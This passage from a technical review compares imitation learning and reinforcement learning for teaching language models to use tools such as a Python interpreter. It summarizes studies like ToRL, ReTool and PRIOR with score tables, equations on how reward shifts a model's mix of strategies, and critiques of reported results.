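Students also inherit their teacher's tendency to write long or short solutions, and teachers differ in this. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the gpt-oss models' solutions as concise and DeepSeek-R1's as generally more detailed. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) took about 283,000 correct text solutions from each of two teachers and had other models compress them to 9–21% of their original length. Students trained on the compressed versions wrote solutions 3 to 19 times shorter than those of students trained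 on the originals.

### Writing programs without an interpreter

Learning a habit by imitation can also weaken an ability the student model already had. In the clearest case, a Qwen3 model's text-only score on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1% after it trained only on tool-using solutions.

Cheng and colleagues reproduce one of the model's failures. The problem concerns the smallest positive whole number that cannot be written as a sum of exactly 7,263 terms, each a power of two with a plus or minus sign. The model wrote a Python function to look for a pattern in small cases, starting with four terms. This would have been a sensible plan if the model had had an interpreter to run the function.

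It had none, so it made up the output. The invented result was that four terms can't make 31, which is false:

$$31 = 16 + 8 + 8 - 1$$

The model treated this as evidence for a general rule and invented more outputs that fit the rule. It eventually repeated nearly the same line of code more than 1,500 times, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens without an answer.

This narrowing is serious because before training the model had a method that suited a text-only problem, and afterwards it kept using one that couldn't work. In the three-strategy example, this would be like a student that still picks brute force 98% of the time after losing access to the interpreter.

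Mixing text-only solutions into the training set brought the text-only score back to 49.0% and kept most of the benefit of tools. This suggests that much of the loss came from the choice of examples, although the score was still about 5 points below the original model's 54.3%. After the later RL stage, Cheng and colleagues report a text-only score of 58.5%, higher than the original model's, so the loss was reversible.

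### Form, substance and noise

The effect of imitation also changes during training. Cheng and colleagues followed a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through fine-tuning and divided what it learned into three stages, which they call form, substance and noise.

In the form stage, which comes early, tool calls become frequent and accuracy falls. Many calls repeat a check or get stuck in a loop, and more solutions run out of tokens. In the substance stage, the calls start to return results that the model needs. In the noise stage, the model has little left to learn from the solutions except the teacher's incidental habits, such as how much it writes.

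During the substance stage, pass@1 and pass@8 both rose, so the student learned to solve more problems within eight attempts, at least for a while. If the narrowing argument were right, pass@8 should have stalled or fallen as the student concentrated on the teacher's methods. However, eight attempts are too few to show whether some rare strategies had disappeared.

Cheng and colleagues recommend using pass@k and solution length, rather than training loss, to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) would also have been a poor guide. The model had a higher pass@1 after 16 passes through the data, in what they call the noise stage, than after 8 passes, in the substance stage, but they judged the earlier version to be the better starting point for RL.

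They used pass@k to choose a stopping point, not to measure a loss of variety. Cobbe and colleagues had measured such a loss in 2021 as a fall in GPT-3's accuracy with a hundred guesses. Their training solutions were written in text and used a calculator only for individual calculations.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@8. Suppose a problem has two possible readings, only one of them correct, and a model uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, is 99.6%. If further training makes the model use the same reading on every attempt at a given problem, and that reading is correct for 55% of problems, both pass@1 and pass@8 become 55%.

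The second model is better for someone who wants only one answer, but the first is more useful for majority voting and RL, because both depend on variety among the samples.

### Situations the teacher never got into

Imitation can also leave a student model unprepared for its own mistakes. A student that copies only successful solutions learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached, so it has no example to follow once it makes an error the teacher would not have made. ToRA-Corpus makes this worse because it contains no examples of a program crashing and then being fixed.

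Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correction to Mastery*, apply a known result about this problem to models that use tools. Suppose a solution has $H$ steps, and at each step there is a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ that the student departs from what the teacher would do. If the departure comes at step $t$, the worst case is that the student gets all $H - t$ remaining steps wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives a limit on the expected number of extra mistakes:

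$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t) = \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.28 mistakes for a solution with 8 steps and 4.06 for one with 29. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the limit. This hardly matters for a typical ToRA solution, which has a single tool call, but it could matter a great deal for a student model that makes 29 calls.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the student model never recovers. In practice, student models sometimes recover because they learned a good deal before fine-tuning and may be able to fix a `SyntaxError` without a demonstration.

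Lyu and colleagues tried to supply the missing situations. They first fine-tuned a student on a small set of teacher solutions, then let it attempt new problems. When it failed, the teacher, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, found the first wrong step and replaced only that one. The student then continued from the corrected step, and the teacher could step in up to five times. Most problems needed at most one correction. The successful solutions, written mostly by the student, became new training data.

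For this method, they prove that the limit grows in proportion to $H$, which would be 0.29 mistakes for 29 steps. The proof assumes that the student's error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ in the situations the student itself gets into, whereas the earlier formula assumes this only for situations the teacher gets into. The result depends mostly on this assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether the training achieves it.

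Their experiments compared three students trained in both ways, without RL. These are average scores over four mathematics tests and four tests of factual questions that require searching:

| Student | Imitation of full teacher solutions | Corrected student solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 40.2 |

All three students improved by about 3 points with what Lyu and colleagues describe as the same data budget. The gain is less certain than it looks, because elsewhere the paper lists the first student's average with corrected solutions as 44.5, which would reduce its gain to 2 points. On the four mathematics tests alone, that student gained 2.6 points, but two of the tests are AIME exams, on which one problem is worth 3.3 points.

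Output space shaping, the method used in ToRA, also starts from the student's mistakes. But in ToRA the teacher writes everything after the cut, while Lyu and colleagues hand control back to the student after one step.

In a related approach, on-policy distillation, the student writes whole solutions and the teacher scores them token by token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* that on-policy distillation can generalize better than training on the teacher's solutions. It takes much more compute, because the student must keep writing new solutions throughout training.

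### Unfamiliar tools

If imitation teaches only particular solutions, student models should do badly with tools they have not seen. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this concern with an example in which a user asks for a joke. The model has a new tool called `jokes_of_the_day()`, but it calls `search()`, which was common in its training data, and gets nothing useful.

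Their tests give a mixed answer. They fine-tuned models on successful solutions by DeepSeek-V3.1 that used online services, and then tested them on a similar benchmark, StableToolBench, and on two unlike the training data. TMDB requires precise requests to a film database, and ToolHop requires several tools in sequence. Scores are in percent:

| Model | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
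| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 43.4 | 69.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after imitation | 53.8 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 47.6 | 79.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, after imitation | 59.1 | 70.0 | 43.7 |

Both models got worse on TMDB and better on ToolHop. The loss on TMDB is what we would expect if imitation narrows a model's strategies, but the gains on ToolHop show that some of what the models learned by imitation carried over to unfamiliar tasks. None of these tasks is a calculation problem. The models that ToRA inspired use the same tool, a Python interpreter, on every problem, so they are probably less at risk of this kind of failure.

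Choi and colleagues tested models using Python to solve mathematics problems and found that imitation helped very little. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on six tests by about one point from 21.5%, while RL with a reward only for right answers raised it by about four. However, they used LoRA for the imitation training, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That may have limited how much the model could learn, so the small gain is not good evidence against imitation in general.

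### Models that hardly used tools to begin with

The three-strategy example assumed that the untrained model started with an even mix, but real reasoning models often start with almost all of their probability on text.

When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on BeyondAIME, it made almost no calls, averaging 0.00 per problem. Its accuracy still fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, and its pass@4 from 79% to 68%. The prompt describing the tool must have caused these drops, so pass@k can fall substantially without any fine-tuning.

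The model's rare calls also helped little. In one problem, it used Burnside's lemma, which takes an average to count arrangements, treating rotations and reflections of an arrangement as the same. The average must be a whole number, so the model's result of $2420/32 = 75.625$ showed that it had miscounted. It then called Python once, using the same wrong counts. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer. The correct answer is 88. A version of the model given Cheng and colleagues' full training, including RL, ran code at several points in the same argument and got the right answer.

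Imitation can lead a model like this to regularly use a strategy it almost never used before. Suppose the student in the example starts by using text on 98% of problems and brute force and the solver on 1% each, and has an accuracy of 60.1%. After it imitates a teacher that uses the solver on 60% of problems, text on 30% and brute force on 10%, it uses all three strategies regularly and its accuracy rises to 71%.

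## Training by reward as a test of the claim about imitation

If imitation confines a student to its teacher's strategies, a model that learns to use tools without a teacher should be free to find better ones. Outcome-reward RL can test this because it rewards a correct final answer regardless of the method used to reach it. Researchers can also apply the same RL to models that first imitated different examples, then measure how much of the difference between them remains.

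### RL with no example solutions

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, object that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions means "restricting models to predetermined tool usage patterns". They skipped that stage and applied RL directly to the base versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

1. Collect 75,149 competition questions with checkable answers, and cut them to 28,740 with a balanced spread of difficulty.
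2. Sample 16 solutions to each question, with a prompt that asks for both text and programs. If a program fails, the model sees only the last line of the error message.
3. Allow one tool call per solution. Software ignores any later code, so the model has to finish in text.
4. Score each solution 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and update the model.

They also tried taking off half a point for code that would not run. The penalty did not help, and they suspect it pushed the model towards programs too simple to fail. Allowing two calls raised the smaller model's average accuracy by about 2 points but made each training step about a fifth slower.

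Over the first 100 steps, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors. These are the final scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent, next to those of the tool-using model that the Qwen team had built on the same base:

| Test | Qwen's tool-using model | ToRL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 78.8 | 82.2 |
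| OlympiadBench | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| Average | 47.4 | 56.1 |

The published average for ToRL is 62.1, but the five scores average 56.1. The lead is therefore 8.6 points, not the 14.7 that Li and colleagues report.

ToRL scores higher on all five tests, which is some evidence that it is the better model. Its lead on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores of 43.3% and 26.7% represent 13 and 8 problems solved, with one greedy attempt at each problem. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

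The bigger difficulty is that the Qwen team also trained its model with RL after SFT. The table therefore compares a base model trained with RL alone to one trained with SFT and then RL, and the two models learned from different questions. The only model in the published comparison that learned by SFT alone, rStar-Math-7B, had no tool. To test the claim about imitation, someone would have to train the same base model on example solutions to the same 28,740 questions.

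Li and colleagues also trained the same base model by RL without an interpreter, and ToRL scored 14 points higher than that version on AIME 2024. This comparison is fairer, but it measures the value of the interpreter.

### Habits from pretraining

The base model was already writing code in 40% of its responses when RL began. Pretraining, like SFT, raises the probability of recorded text, so a model that skips SFT has still learned by imitation, but from a much larger and more varied collection.

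Experiments with random rewards show how much this can matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes a dispute about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the larger of ToRL's two base models. RL with random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause:

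- Random rewards may amplify a habit of reasoning in code that the model already had. RL algorithms usually clip their updates, which limits how far one step can change a probability, and clipping may favour whatever the model does most.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this into the hypothesis that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
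- The effect may come from the strength of the model. On this view, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family gain from random rewards too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format, which can shift the baseline considerably. The studies used different prompts and models, so nobody has settled the question.

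For ToRL, this means that a rise in code use under RL is not by itself evidence that the model discovered the value of code, because the reward may have reinforced a habit that was already strong. All of Li and colleagues' training runs used Qwen2.5-Math. A run with random rewards, or one on a Llama model, would help to separate the two explanations. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, so ToRL's lead there is harder to dismiss, though it is only four problems.

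### RL after imitation

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, criticize imitation for the same reason as Li and colleagues but keep it as a first stage. They took long solutions written in text and had a model replace the hand calculations with code and its output. After discarding solutions with wrong answers, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest for two passes. They then trained it by RL with a Python interpreter, using the same reward of 1 or −1.

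These are the scores in percent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | not reported |
| SFT and RL, both in text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| SFT on tool use | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT on tool use, then RL with the interpreter | 67.0 | 49.3 |

On AIME 2024, imitation added 14 points and RL another 26. If imitation had limited the model to the demonstrated way of using tools, RL should have added little.

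RL also changed how the model worked. By the end of training, its programs were nearly five times as long as at the start, and it called the interpreter earlier in each solution. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The demonstrations had used code mainly to replace calculation by hand, so the longer programs suggest that the model learned to use code for more than that. Its responses became less varied in one respect, as almost 98% of them contained code by the end.

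Feng and colleagues did not run RL with the interpreter on a model that had skipped SFT. Their results show that a model can improve a great deal after imitation, but that model might have done as well or better without imitation.

The amount of imitation before RL also matters. Cheng and colleagues started RL from three versions of their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the fine-tuning data, one from each of the stages they call form, substance and noise. Only the run that started after 8 passes stayed stable. The other two improved for a time and then collapsed.

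Cheng and colleagues explain the two failures differently. After one pass, the model called Python often but had not learned to use it well, and RL reinforced this poor use. The collapse after 16 passes was more surprising because that version had a higher pass@1. They trace it to a numerical problem. During RL, one program generates the solutions and another computes the updates, and both should assign the same probability to each token. The gap between their probabilities was about five times as large for the model with 16 passes as for the one with 8, which they attribute to overfitting to the teacher.

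That would be a harmful effect of too much imitation, but it would come from unstable training rather than from the missing strategies in the narrowing argument. RL on these models can also collapse for reasons unrelated to imitation. In another comparison, it collapsed when Cheng and colleagues used each batch of attempts for four updates, and was stable when they used each batch once.

From a suitable starting point, RL raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BeyondAIME with Python from 53.3% to 71.3%. Part of that gain may come from the training questions, because Cheng and colleagues built a new set for the RL stage at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

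The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual view, that SFT supplies basic reasoning behaviour and RL refines it. It also cites studies in which SFT made later RL worse, and concludes that the benefit of SFT depends on the conditions.

### Imitation and RL on the same task

Few studies train the same model by imitation alone, by RL alone and by both. One that does is about chemistry. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained three small models to answer questions that need two to six tool calls each, such as looking up a compound's identifier and then its molecular weight. These are the shares of 200 test questions that each model answered correctly, in percent:

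| Model | Untrained | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

SFT alone beat RL alone on all three models. Adding RL after SFT slightly raised the scores of both Qwen models and lowered the Llama model's score by 5.5 points, or 11 questions.

Dariani and colleagues point out two disadvantages for RL that weaken this result as evidence for imitation. First, the reward depended on how well the model's tool calls matched a reference sequence, not on its answer. A model that reached the right answer by a different route would score badly, so RL could not teach it one. Second, the SFT examples ended with a complete answer in words, and the RL-only models had no such examples to copy. The experiment still shows that copying a reference solution is an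 efficient way to learn when that solution alone defines success.

It also bears on whether models can learn to repair errors that their examples never contain. Every reference sequence consists of calls that worked. In one solution from RL training, the model misspells an argument as `compound CID`, gets an error message, and repeats the call with `compound_CID`. Li and colleagues give a similar example from ToRL, in which the model fixes a Python type error.

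The example shows that a student trained only on error-free solutions can still recover from an error. Dariani and colleagues conclude that supervision can't be the source of this skill. Their reference sequences can't be, but the model may have learned to fix code in earlier training. To show that the skill came from RL, one would have to count repairs before and after RL training.

### Similar scores with different habits

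The clearest evidence that imitation has a lasting effect comes from a model that works with images. Hu, Lee and colleagues (*PRIOR*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B one tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python. They fine-tuned three copies of the model on separate sets of 2,000 solutions. All three sets included the same 500 solutions without tools. The other 1,500 solutions had one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. The sets had about the same total length.

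All three copies then went through the same RL, with the same questions in the same order and a reward only for right answers. These are the results on 6,431 test questions, in percent:

| Calls per tool-using example | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | Used a tool after SFT | Used a tool after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| 2–3 | 47.4 | 67.7 | 58.5 | 20.8 |
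| 4 or more | 43.5 | 66.2 | 50.6 | 5.4 |

RL brought the three models to nearly the same accuracy but widened the difference in how often they use tools. One uses them on three quarters of questions and another on one in twenty.

None of these habits improved accuracy much. When Hu, Lee and colleagues removed the tools, the first model scored the same and the other two scored nearly 3 points higher. So the model that largely stopped using its tools lost little accuracy. These results show that a habit learned by imitation can affect what a model does after RL, but not that the effect is harmful.

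They suspect that the cause is the reasoning before each tool call, which averaged 623 tokens in the examples with one call and 161 in those with four or more. A model that copies the examples with four or more calls learns to call tools without thinking much about whether a call would help.

To test this, they took the examples with the most calls and kept only those with the longest average reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the training text. They repeated these examples to keep the total amount of SFT the same. Over three runs, accuracy after RL averaged 69.6%, compared with 67.5% for the full set. In one run, a random quarter with a similar mix of examples gave 68.4%, compared with 69.8% for the selected quarter. In another test, halving the reasoning before each call in otherwise identical examples lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 65.9%.

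The differences are small but all in the same direction. Longer RL did not make the two models' rates of tool use converge either. After twice as many updates, the model trained on the full set used tools on 0.1% of questions, while the model trained on the selected quarter used them on 19.1%, up from 5.2% halfway through.

Other work finds that examples with many tool calls can prepare a model well for RL. Hu, Lee and colleagues cite one such study, *ASTER*, and suggest that the reasoning attached to each call may explain the disagreement.

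### How reward changes the mix of strategies

PRIOR also contains an idealized equation for what RL does to a model's solutions to a single question:

$$\frac{\partial p(\tau, t)}{\partial t} = \big(R(\tau) - A(t)\big)\, p(\tau, t)$$

Here $p(\tau,t)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ after training for time $t$. $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $A(t)$ is the model's current accuracy on the question. Correct trajectories become more likely and wrong ones less likely, and both changes slow as the remaining trajectories become more alike in reward.

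Hu, Lee and colleagues use it to derive how often a model uses tools. If $I$ is the share of attempts with a tool, $C$ the accuracy of those attempts and $D$ the accuracy of the rest, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

Tool use grows only if attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one. Calling a tool earns nothing by itself.

The first equation also has a consequence for the narrowing argument. Take two correct trajectories, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Both have $R = 1$, so

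$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p(\tau_1,t)}{p(\tau_2,t)} = (1 - A(t)) - (1 - A(t)) = 0$$

Their ratio never changes. If imitation has made one correct solution 98 times as likely as another, it is still 98 times as likely after any amount of RL. Only the wrong trajectories fade away. In the long run, a strategy that starts with share $s_j$ and succeeds with probability $c_j$ therefore ends with the share

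$$\frac{s_j c_j}{\sum_k s_k c_k}$$

In the earlier example, brute force works 50% of the time, the solver 80% and text 60%. For the student that imitated a brute-force teacher, the products are $0.98 \times 0.5 = 0.490$, $0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008$ and $0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.006$, which add up to 0.504. Dividing each by the total gives the final mix, in percent:

| Starting point | Brute force | Solver | Text |
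|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix, before RL | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Even mix, after RL | 26.3 | 42.1 | 31.6 |
| Brute-force imitator, before RL | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brute-force imitator, after RL | 97.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Both models end up with perfect accuracy, since only correct trajectories are left. RL has recovered all the accuracy lost by imitating the wrong teacher, but the imitator is still almost as narrow as before. This is because RL favours the solver only while brute force fails more often, and RL also removes the brute-force attempts that fail. When the imitator's accuracy has risen from 50% to 90%, it still uses brute force 97.4% of the time.

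### How far to trust the calculation

Hu, Lee and colleagues say that the equation does not exactly describe the RL algorithm they used. It treats every trajectory as separate, while a real model uses the same parameters for all trajectories and questions. It also assumes unlimited training and no restriction on the size of the updates.

Some of the omissions make the equation overstate the prospects of rare strategies. It uses exact probabilities, but real RL learns from a handful of samples and cannot reinforce a solver attempt that the model never makes. With five attempts per question, as in PRIOR, the brute-force imitator would try only brute force on $0.98^5$, or 90%, of the questions. With ToRL's 16 attempts, the figure would be 72%.

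A more important assumption, which has the opposite effect, is that success is a matter of luck, so that brute force succeeds on half of the attempts at any given question. Often, though, a method works on some problems and fails on others however many times the model tries it. Suppose that each strategy always works or always fails on a given problem, independently of the other two and with the same overall success rates as before. Applying the equation to each problem separately then gives a brute-force imitator that uses brute force 53% of the time, the solver 28% and text 18%.

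The difference comes from the problems that brute force never solves. On these, RL rewards only the rare attempts that use another method, and with enough training such attempts become the most common. So a narrow model trained with RL keeps its usual strategy if that strategy fails only occasionally, but learns to use another if it fails consistently on some problems.

PRIOR's results provide a rough check. After SFT on the examples with the most calls, the model used tools in 50.6% of attempts and was right 43.5% of the time. Without access to tools, it was right 63.5% of the time. If that was also its accuracy when it chose not to use them, its attempts with tools must have been right only about 24% of the time. The formula for the final share then gives a minimum of $0.506 \times 0.24 / 0.435$, or about 28%, but tool use fell to 5.4%. For the examples with two or three calls, the same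 estimate gives a minimum of 46%, but the observed share was 20.8%.

The estimate treats thousands of different questions as if they were one, so it could be fairly inaccurate. But it suggests that RL can change habits considerably more than the proportions argument allows, at least when a habit leads to many wrong answers.

### Common solutions and new ones

In the equation, RL only redistributes probability among trajectories that the model could already produce. Measurements of pass@k show whether that is roughly true in practice. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, trained a model to use a calculator on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned it on examples with calculator calls and then applied four RL algorithms, which differ mainly in how they turn rewards into updates. These are the scores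 on 1,024 new puzzles, in percent:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.8 | 59.6 | 73.7 |
| SFT, then RLOO | 56.6 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then RLOO++ | 56.8 | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 44.8 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| SFT, then DAPO | 66.0 | 72.7 | 76.6 |

The best algorithm for single attempts, DAPO, added 30 points to pass@1 but only 3 to pass@16. RLOO++ lowered pass@16 by 3 points. Given enough attempts, the model could already solve most of the puzzles before RL that it could solve afterward. Xu and Wang cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found the same pattern.

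One reason is that the algorithms compare attempts at the same puzzle, so a puzzle the model always fails gives them nothing to reinforce. DAPO discards these puzzles and those the model always solves, which together made up 61% of the puzzles in this experiment.

If this pattern is general, it matters whether imitation makes a strategy rare or removes it. RL can recover a rare strategy that works where others fail, but it has little chance of recovering one that never appears among the samples. The experiment can't show which happened, because Xu and Wang don't report the model's pass@16 before SFT. Sixteen attempts are also too few to rule out strategies that appear once in hundreds of attempts.

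Lin and Xu's results at 256 attempts are a partial exception, which they put down to the strategies that an interpreter makes feasible.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known evidence against imitation comes from tasks without an interpreter. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on one version of a task and tested it on another. One task is a card version of the Game of 24, in which the model has to use all four cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the changed version, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule.

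Under the training rule a king counts as 10, so a model given a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2 can answer $10 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 24$. Under the new rule the king counts as 13, and one solution is $(13 - 9) \times 3 \times 2 = 24$. A model that has memorized the training rule will keep writing 10 for the king.

The other task is finding a route through a city from written directions. The model learns with compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "left". For each task, one copy of the model continued with SFT and another switched to RL, with equal computing power. These are the scores under the changed rules, in percent:

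| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The gains from RL on the card game were modest and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. RL improved the text version by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. The losses from SFT were more striking, especially on navigation, where the model almost completely lost an ability it had at the start.

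In Chu and colleagues' experiments, RL still needed some SFT first. When they applied RL to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which their software could not extract an answer to reward. ToRL's base model did not have this problem. RL also failed when it started from a model with too much SFT. It could not restore performance under the changed rules, and the model kept applying the rule it had trained on. This is the most direct evidence that imitation can do damage that later RL does not undo, although it concerns a memorized rule and not a choice between methods.

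Several replies attribute the failure of SFT to the examples or the training schedule:

- *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) blames fixed prompts. If the instructions are the same in every training example, a model has no reason to read them. With varied instructions and written reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat RL on changed rules and on harder problems, including card games with five cards.
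- *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) blames short training, among other things. Its researchers reproduced an earlier finding that SFT on mathematical reasoning transfers poorly to other subjects, then trained for longer and got a different result. The quality of the data and the strength of the base model also mattered.
- *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that work with images, but looks for the reason in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples.

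*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) is the reply closest to the question of strategies. Comparisons of the two methods often give RL an advantage because it generates a huge number of fresh attempts, while SFT reuses a fixed set of solutions. When the researchers gave SFT as many generated solutions, drawn from a carefully chosen mix of sources, it could generalize better than RL. They link the improvement to better coverage of "tail methods", which are rare ways of solving a problem.

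That supports the narrowing argument's premise that the range of methods in the examples affects how well a student handles new problems. Gou and colleagues supposed the same when they added output space shaping to ToRA. But it weakens the argument's conclusion, because a student can learn a wide range of methods by imitation if the examples contain them.
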